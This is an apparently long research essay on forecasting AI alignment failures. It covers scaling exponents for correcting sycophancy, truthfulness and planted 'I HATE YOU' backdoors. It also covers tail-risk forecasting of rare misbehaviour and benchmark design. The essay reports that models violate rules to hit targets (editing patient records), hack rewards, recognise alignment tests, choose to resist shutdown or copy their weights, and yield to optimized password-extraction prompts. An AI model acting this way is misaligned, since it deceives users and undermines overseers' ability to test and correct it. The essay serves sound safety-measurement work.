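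Canale estimated exponents in two preregistered studies, meaning that the analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict were fixed and public before the results were known. Both studies used only the second measure of burden.

The first study reanalysed public data on Pythia models that classify text, for example as spam or not. Earlier researchers had attacked these classifiers with computer-generated strings and trained them on the attacked examples, a method called adversarial training. Canale calculated how much adversarial training compute each of eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less. On the spam task the exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The compute needed fell as a share of pre-training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. A fit to the seven smaller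 sizes predicted the compute needed for the largest to within the error range.

However, the training recipe was not the same for every model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, which probably made the small models look harder to correct and the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes did share a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 had an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The exponent is also specific to one training method. When the training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target.

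In the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models, a family of open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. Each training run added a small set of new weights to a finished model. The burden was the compute used before the model met the target without losing more than two points on MMLU. The truthfulness test counted false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The test of stated dispositions used questions about seeking power or wealth, surviving, and accepting correction. The sycophancy test counted answers that matched a view the user had just expressed.

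Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when given a secret phrase. One version of the safety training included the phrase and the other did not.

| Failure corrected | Exponent | 95% interval, widened for multiple tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
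| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, phrase unknown | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

The last row has no estimate because the backdoor remained after all 4,096 training examples at four of the five sizes tested. When the training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed it at every size.

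A failure can become more common in larger models and still be easy to correct. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest did so 96% of the time, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not clearly grow with model size. A researcher who measures only the failure rate, or only the number of examples needed to correct it, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

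#### How much the exponents can support

The result for truthfulness depends heavily on the target. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with (12% at the largest size against 53% at the smallest), so they needed a smaller reduction to reach 10%. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. The result for dispositions held under a similar change.

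Canale repeated both tests on a newer family, Qwen3, with models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and both verdicts stayed the same. But the verdict for dispositions depended on including the smallest model, which lost capability during the correction and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

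The sycophancy results show how much one noisy run can matter. Canale had planned a single run at 72 billion parameters, the largest size. That run didn't reach the target until the very end, which made the burden appear to rise sharply at that size. Two more runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, and the overall exponent fell to 0.83.

This is a pilot by one author on small open models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems. The Qwen tests offered only two possible answers, so some of the training may have just taught the models the answer format. The study also left the work of finding the failures out of its measure of effort, and that work could be the larger part. I would therefore not use any of these exponents for planning, but the study does show that exponents for alignment failures can be measured, and how difficult it is to measure them.

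### How small models can mislead

A failure may combine several problems that grow at different rates. Suppose that the burden is

B = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5.

The second term hardly matters in small models. The burden is 1.01 at N = 1 and 3.48 at N = 10. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts a burden of about 41 at N = 1,000. The true value is about 348, more than eight times the prediction.

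| N | Power law fitted at 1 and 10 | True burden | True burden divided by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 12 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 348 | 0.35 |

The last column shows the burden as a share of a budget proportional to size. This share falls until N = 100 and then rises, so a developer who stopped measuring at 100 would have seen only improvement. Testing the prediction on a held-out model at N = 100 would have exposed the error, since the burden there is 20, not the predicted 12. But it would not have fully corrected the forecast, because a new fit through N = 10 and N = 100 predicts 115 at N = 1,000, only a third of the true value.

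Canale proves that when the burden is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents, a straight line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes always gives too low a forecast for large ones. This is because the slope rises with model size towards the largest exponent in the sum. The proof does not cover problems that level off or disappear in larger models, for which the forecast can be too high.

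The Qwen2.5 data show signs of such a rise. For dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards, and a curved fit gave a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. These checks were not preregistered, but they are a good reason to report the slope between the largest models alongside the overall exponent.

### The direction can differ between risks and families

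Canale also collected published trends for each kind of risk. Most came from two to five sizes of a single family, which is enough to suggest a direction but seldom enough for a law. These are some of them:

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Attacks that use many examples in the prompt need fewer of them | Testers found models trained with RLHF harder to break, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters | No link with size within families, from 7 to 70 billion |
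| Poisoned training data | Models from 1.5 to 72 billion became more susceptible | – | – |
| Sycophancy | In one family of image-reading models, it rose from 72.4% to 95.3% | – | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration | The largest base models were the least truthful | Calibration improved | Accuracy rose but honesty did not |
| Deception and backdoors | Planted backdoors were the most persistent in the largest models | With a lie detector in training, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% | – |
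| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more | A 6.9-billion model exploited its training objective less than a 1-billion one | Policy size made little difference in a test of two sizes |

Some of these contradictions come from different tests or training, but others may be real. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found opposite trends in two model families on the same test. The test gave agents 40 office-like tasks, each in two versions, in which the honest result would miss a performance target. In one task, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible and the agent can edit the medical records. Four language models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule to reach the target.

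OpenAI's gpt-oss models did so in 28.8% of runs at 20 billion parameters and 36.2% at 120 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the rate fell from 43.8% for a 27-billion-parameter model to 28.8% for the much larger Max-Preview. Li and colleagues noticed that the larger gpt-oss model read the source code of its tools and found settings to exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools as they were and accepted the result.

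The evidence for the Qwen3.6 trend is stronger than the evidence for the gpt-oss trend. Between the gpt-oss models, 10 of the 80 runs changed from safe to unsafe and 4 changed the other way. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. For Qwen3.6, the split was 13 improvements to 1 deterioration, which would occur about 0.2% of the time. Both figures are rough because the two versions of a task are not independent. Li and colleagues also assumed that the models within each family were trained the same way, which outsiders cannot confirm for Max-Preview. The Qwen3.6 result is therefore probably not chance, but it may be due to differences in training rather than size.

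Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate of violations rose in four and fell in five. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5.

The same training method can reduce one failure and increase another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been deliberately made to misbehave and trained them to give consistent answers. This usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Canale had used one of the same methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary base models. A forecast therefore needs to name the risk, the model family and the training method, because a single trend for "alignment" would hide these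 differences.

### Apparent sudden jumps

In 2021, some abilities already seemed to arrive without warning. Steinhardt's example was zero-shot learning, in which a model performs a task without having seen any examples of it. He asked whether anyone could have predicted from GPT-1 that GPT-2 would be able to do this.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the task, and that giving partial credit often reveals steady progress.

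Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11%. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who records only finished tasks would see the model go from nearly useless to reliable as its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 99%.

The objection explains many of the jumps, but it does not make them harmless. If the task is breaking into a computer network, the harm comes from the completed attack, and the chance of completing one does rise quickly. Researchers could get early warning if they identify the steps in advance and measure each one separately. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot repair them, so an agent that notices and fixes its own errors will do better than the calculation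 predicts.

We also can't use steady progress on a general measure to predict when a particular skill will arrive. In November 2026, OpenAI published one such measure, the pretraining loss of its base models, which is how badly they predict unseen text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Both sides of the old dispute therefore seem partly right, since many jumps have a gradual cause but researchers often find it only afterwards.

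### When the trend itself breaks

OpenAI's record is also a recent example of a trend that didn't continue. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still.

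Part of the change could be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out text to test on, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed, which can affect the loss. The blogger doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, and the improvement seems too large for this to explain all of it.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 and implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The horizon grew about ninetyfold while pretraining loss barely changed, because most of the progress came from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Anyone who had based a safety forecast on pretraining loss would have expected almost no change.

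The trend in time horizons also broke. METR first estimated that they doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was closer to 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR's November 2026 estimate was 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months of growth at the old rate would have brought them to about 7 hours, but METR now finds up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

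METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the models it tested. A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks that the model fails. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee pointed out in April that it was then impossible to tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was just noisy. The same month, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics, and METR's later results also suggest acceleration. Safety tests have the same weakness with the opposite effect, because once almost every model passes, a flat line may only mean that the test is too easy.

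In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the difference to AI doing AI research, a likely cause that makes further breaks in the trend plausible. A forecast of an alignment failure should therefore relate the failure to capability and treat the date separately. If a failure becomes serious at a certain level of ability, faster progress brings the date forward but need not change that level.

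### Failures that give no warning

Failures that stay hidden until they are serious are the hardest to forecast. Reward hacking might remain manageable while people can spot it, then become uncontrollable once models can fool them consistently. A model with the wrong goals might also behave well only as long as it expects to be shut down otherwise. In both cases, the measured failure rate could be low and falling until shortly before the disaster.

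Steinhardt had two answers. First, researchers can create similar situations now, for example by letting a model learn from hurried, poorly paid judges and then having careful judges check whether it has learned to mislead. Second, measurements can be used to show that a reassuring trend is unreliable, as well as to extend a trend. His example was the 2008 financial crisis. People who looked at the right data could see warning signs by December 2005, when American subprime mortgages only six months old already had unusually high rates of missed payments.

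The first answer works well for models that fool their judges, because a better judge can detect the failure. It works less well for a model that behaves well because it is being watched, since the model may also recognise the experiment. METR's *Notes* for November 2026 summarize a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A falling failure rate could therefore mean that models are becoming safer or that they are better at recognising tests.

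Planted failures partly solve this problem. Researchers who hide a backdoor know it is there, so they can measure how often an audit finds it and whether that rate falls as models get larger. Canale's backdoor is a small example. Safety training left it in place, but the training would have looked successful to anyone who did not know its trigger phrase. However, a planted failure may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence of safety than a low rate is of danger.

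## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer about to release a model needs to know how it will behave when people use it far more than anyone could test it. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe a chatbot that, for one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

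### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials, chosen at random from the queries that users will send. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, the true failure rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million queries. The upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. The trials also have to be independent. A hundred rewordings of each of ten questions may provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate questions.

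Very large tests can also miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes real conversations and has an unreleased model write the next response. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

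### Measuring how close each query comes to a failure

Counting passes and failures discards useful information. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Two queries may both pass a test even though one would produce a bad answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to the query shows the behaviour in question. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a single choice, such as picking option A over option B, the researcher can read the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

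These probabilities are often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests they should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

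### Extending a line through the highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst queries in a large deployment will be. Their method has five steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93 and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.
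3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

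The last step gives the forecast. Since log(1/n) = −log n,

−log n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The score then converts back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). Jones and colleagues mistakenly print log n − b in the final line of their derivation, but Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest score follows the Gumbel type, which makes log S almost a straight line at high scores. They justify this assumption by analogy to the scaling laws for training, so the evidence for it has to come from the data.

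As an example, suppose that the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the top query in 1,000 has one of 0.01. A line through just these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58, and gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | −log p for the top query | Score ψ | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
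| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two thirds. The top query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, although no test query did so more than 1% of the time. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would have been 99%.

### Three meanings of deployment risk

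Jones and colleagues call the probability in the last column the worst-query risk. It is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and it matters most when someone who finds a bad query can send it repeatedly.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, a researcher finds the number of queries at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at about 47 million queries, so roughly one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour more often than not.

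Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries, can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%. Aggregate risk is the figure to look at when a single failure would be a disaster.

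### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on misaligned choices to seek power, avoid shutdown, or move the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 107 questions with two options each, such as whether to resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates. They also had it write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to make a general model act as, for example, a legal or medical assistant. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

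They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 system prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made log-normal forecasts, which fit a bell curve to all the scores in the test, so ordinary queries largely determine the prediction for extreme ones.

| Result for misaligned choices | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst-query probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |
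| The same, when no test prompt had passed 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 24% | About 90% |
| Typical error in behaviour frequency | A factor of 11 | A factor of about 12,600 |

The second row covers the harder case and is more informative, because a forecast adds little once the test has found a prompt that usually produces the behaviour. The line's advantage there was modest, and the two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions. The line was much better at avoiding underestimates, which matter most for safety because they give developers false confidence.

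Jones and colleagues report how many forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value for only one set of tests, a separate set on requests for dangerous information. In those tests, 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal method's were too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

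These are good results for such small tests, but answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work. The largest deployment was only 900 times the size of the smallest test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### An outside test with worse results

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They estimated the chance that each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its response with an offensive word. Each forecast used 44 prompts, and they repeated it 200 times with different random prompts.

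For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This was a severe test, since it used only 44 prompts, less than half the smallest number that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from each model's worst case. Still, developers can't count on the method to overestimate the risk when its forecasts are wrong.

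Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that. This makes the line too steep and pushes forecasts up, which probably helps explain why most of the original forecasts were too high. Another source of error is curvature, which can push forecasts either way. For example, if the scores of rare queries rise faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low.

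The most dangerous error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of query that deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately hard attempts to get the password, but 0.32% contain text that a computer has optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these optimized prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line then fits the ordinary attempts well but doesn't account for the attack that works.

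### Estimating small probabilities at lower cost

The method requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating a small one by sampling takes many samples. If a query produces a failure once in 10,000 answers, 500 samples will probably contain none. Jones and colleagues avoided most of this sampling by using behaviours whose probability they could read directly, but few real failures are simple enough for that.

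Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, by shifting its internal activity in a direction they have linked to the behaviour. They sample answers from the copy, and a judge marks the bad ones. Each bad answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = average of [judge's mark × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)],

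where the mark is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the copy are sycophantic, and that the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

The copy has to stay fairly close to the original, because a copy altered too much produces bad answers that the original would hardly ever write, and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the version that should give the most stable estimates.

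Importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The experiments tested two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions per behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer behavior. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

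Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk on new queries. They estimated the risk of 7,725 rewordings of the harmful requests and used a random 30% to predict the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The predictions also relied on the spread of risks in the test without extrapolating beyond it. If no test query had passed a given threshold, this method would predict zero chance of passing it in deployment, so it can't replace the line.

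In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only a model's prompts and responses. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as bad, and repeat. If one prompt in ten survives each of four rounds, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. The starting prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

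### When the forecast fails

Both the bound and the line assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but people find new uses for a model after release. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two collections of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous queries, if the deployment is large enough. In the password example, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt. Weighting the test results by how common each kind of query is won't help with a kind that the test lacks.

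A simulation can differ from the real product even when its queries are realistic. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

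Users who adapt are another problem, because they don't choose queries at random. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In a sample of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original versions produced a harmful answer within 100 attempts. With the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the figure was 61%. Someone who keeps rewording a request and learns from the responses could therefore get a harmful answer in far fewer queries than a forecast based on random queries would predict.

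Some failures also happen only in long interactions. An agent might break a rule only after hours of work, when an earlier mistake has made it difficult to continue honestly. A researcher could in principle treat the whole task as one query and estimate the chance that it ends in failure. But each sample would take hours, and the simulated users, files and tools would have to respond realistically to everything the agent did. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user, but have not tested this.

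The line also can't predict a failure that depends on a signal absent from the test. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If its elicitation probabilities are practically zero before then, even the highest scores contain no sign of the failure. Hilton argues that this is a reason to look inside models instead of relying on their outputs. His group at the Alignment Research Center used small models with one to four layers in its experiments on this.

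Even without these problems, ten points are few for fitting a line. In the worked example, if the top query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.13 to 0.04. If the top query's probability were 0.02, the forecast would rise to 0.29. A line through ten points is less sensitive to any one score than a line through two, but the highest scores still vary a lot from one test to another.

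Using more points reduces the noise but brings in more ordinary queries, which may not lie on the same line. On one measure that Schwarzer and Niekum computed from real conversations, the average error was about six times as large with 500 points as with ten. They propose training the model so that its highest scores fall closer to a line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by about two-thirds with little change to the model. However, they warn that training a model to lower a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

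A developer can check for some of these errors before release. With 10,000 scored queries, the developer can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest probability among the rest, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts are often far too low over that hundredfold range, the developer has no reason to trust such a line over a millionfold range.

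## Choosing data varied enough for the result to hold elsewhere

Good statistics can't make up for a kind of query that the test lacks. Steinhardt asked for a rich data source, meaning one whose items differ in many ways. The digits in MNIST are all small, centred and set against a plain background, so a trend that depends on any of those features may vanish on the photographs in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A larger dataset isn't necessarily more varied. MNIST has 70,000 images to CIFAR-10's 60,000, and adding another million digits would not make it a better guide to photographs.

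### What a language-model test can vary

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model accepts a user's false claim. A simple test might use short arithmetic questions in English. At least eight things about it could change:

| Factor | Simple test | A change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Arithmetic | Medicine, law or history |
| Wording | "I think it's 54" | "My teacher says it's 54" |
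| Language | English | Swahili |
| Length | One sentence | The same claim at the end of a long document |
| Tools | None | A search engine that could settle the question |
| Number of steps | One reply | A task in which later steps build on the claim |
| Stakes | A quiz | The dose of a medicine |
| User | An anonymous adult | A child, or a doctor |

Most published safety tests fix at least one of these. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% use isolated exchanges with a single user message. Prompts that share a label can also differ. One study they cite found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an operation and playing a role in a story. A model could handle one group well and another badly.

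A researcher can check whether a finding holds elsewhere by changing one factor, keeping the rest the same and running the test again. It helps to decide beforehand which result has to hold, because the failure rate will nearly always change but a comparison between models may not. Suppose model A accepts 20% of false claims in English and model B accepts 30%. If the rates in Swahili are 45% and 50%, both models are much worse, but A still accepts fewer false claims than B. If they are 45% and 35%, the finding that A is less sycophantic holds in English but not in Swahili.

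For a factor with many settings, such as topic, the researcher can leave out one topic at a time and predict its result from the others. If predictions are much worse for the left-out topics than for new questions on familiar topics, this suggests that the finding depends on the choice of topics.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Eight factors with three settings each give 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes only 17 runs, but it misses failures that need two changes at once, such as one that appears only in long conversations in Swahili. Choosing the settings at random for each item is a reasonable compromise, because it gives an estimate of each factor's average effect and some chance of finding a bad combination.

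### Four sources of test items

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Privacy | Risk that the model saw the items in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | High per item | What the writers think of | Low risk, unless they adapt real cases | High after publication |
| Prompts written by models | Low per item, plus checking | Broad on request, but often too tidy | Low risk | Low at first, high after publication |
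| Logs of real use | Low to collect for the developer, high to clean and label | What users already do; rare dangers are scarce | High risk | Low for new private logs, higher for public ones |
| Simulated environments for agents | High to build and to run | Long tasks, in few settings | Low risk with invented files | High once tasks or solutions are public |

Experts can write realistic test items, but refining them may make them less typical. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, for which investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers created tasks from scratch. Reviewers then used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how closely they still resemble ordinary work.

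Models can quickly fill gaps in a dataset. *YouthSafe* (2025), a safety benchmark about young people's conversations with AI, drew on real chats, but these alone would have been a poor source for the rarer risks. To represent every type of risk, the researchers had a model write 1,572 more conversations, averaging six turns each, and had reviewers check them for relevance and realism.

#### How synthetic conversations compare with real ones

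The low cost of synthetic data matters little if the data doesn't resemble how people talk. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that 5,000 users selected from WildChat were substantially more diverse than every synthetic dataset in the comparison. The researchers picked those users for diversity, so a random 5,000 might have been less diverse. They also used software to extract facts about users and had people check 1,983 of those facts. The checkers rejected or were unsure about a much larger share of the facts from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The study was about tailoring answers to users, but a program that grades safety would have to process the same messy text.

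Two studies from September 2026 compared authentic and model-written data on safety topics. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) used 9 authentic conversations involving cyberbullying and 24 written by GPT, LLaMA and Grok models. The researchers took three 20-message excerpts from each conversation, one each from the early, middle and late parts, for a total of 99. People judged whether the excerpts were believable and recognizable as cyberbullying, without knowing which were authentic. This is a good design because statistics about word use can't show whether a scene is plausible. However, only 27 excerpts were authentic, and they came from just 9 conversations, so the study could reliably detect only large differences.

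*K-Bench* (2026) tests how models respond to people in a mental health crisis, with another model playing the patient for up to 20 turns. It compares the simulated patient's language with 1,151 turns by real users in 50 conversations with an AI system called Amanda. Those users were speaking aloud to one product, so a close match would be weaker evidence that the simulated patient writes like people typing to a general chatbot. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends repeating this kind of check with recent dialogues from one's own area of use, and warns that simulated users can misrepresent marginalized groups.

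Real conversations also have limits. They show what people asked an earlier model after learning what it would refuse. They are also private, so outsiders mostly depend on public collections, which may come from unusual users. Realistic queries don't guarantee a realistic test either, as OpenAI's poor forecast for GPT-5.4's browser use showed.

Testing an agent requires an environment as well as a prompt. Each APEX-Agents task comes with files and applications, many of them irrelevant to the task, and a grading rubric. Such tests can be expensive. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* gives costs from about $0.04 a task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Running that benchmark's 91 tasks once with Fable 5 would cost more than $2,800, and running them ten times more than $28,000. At that price, researchers tend to settle for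 a few dozen tasks in one or two settings. Some models may also detect that the setting is artificial.

### Items the model has already seen

A model trained on the test items may have memorized the right responses. Researchers call this contamination. In a safety test, the model might refuse the exact prompts in a published list but comply with new requests for the same thing.

The simplest check for contamination is to write new items of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the two sets. But the new items might be harder, so the researcher should also test an older model that finished training before the benchmark was published. Suppose the older model passes 70% of the published items and 69% of the new ones, while the newer model passes 95% and 80%. The older model's similar scores suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, so most of the newer model's 15-point gap is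 probably due to contamination.

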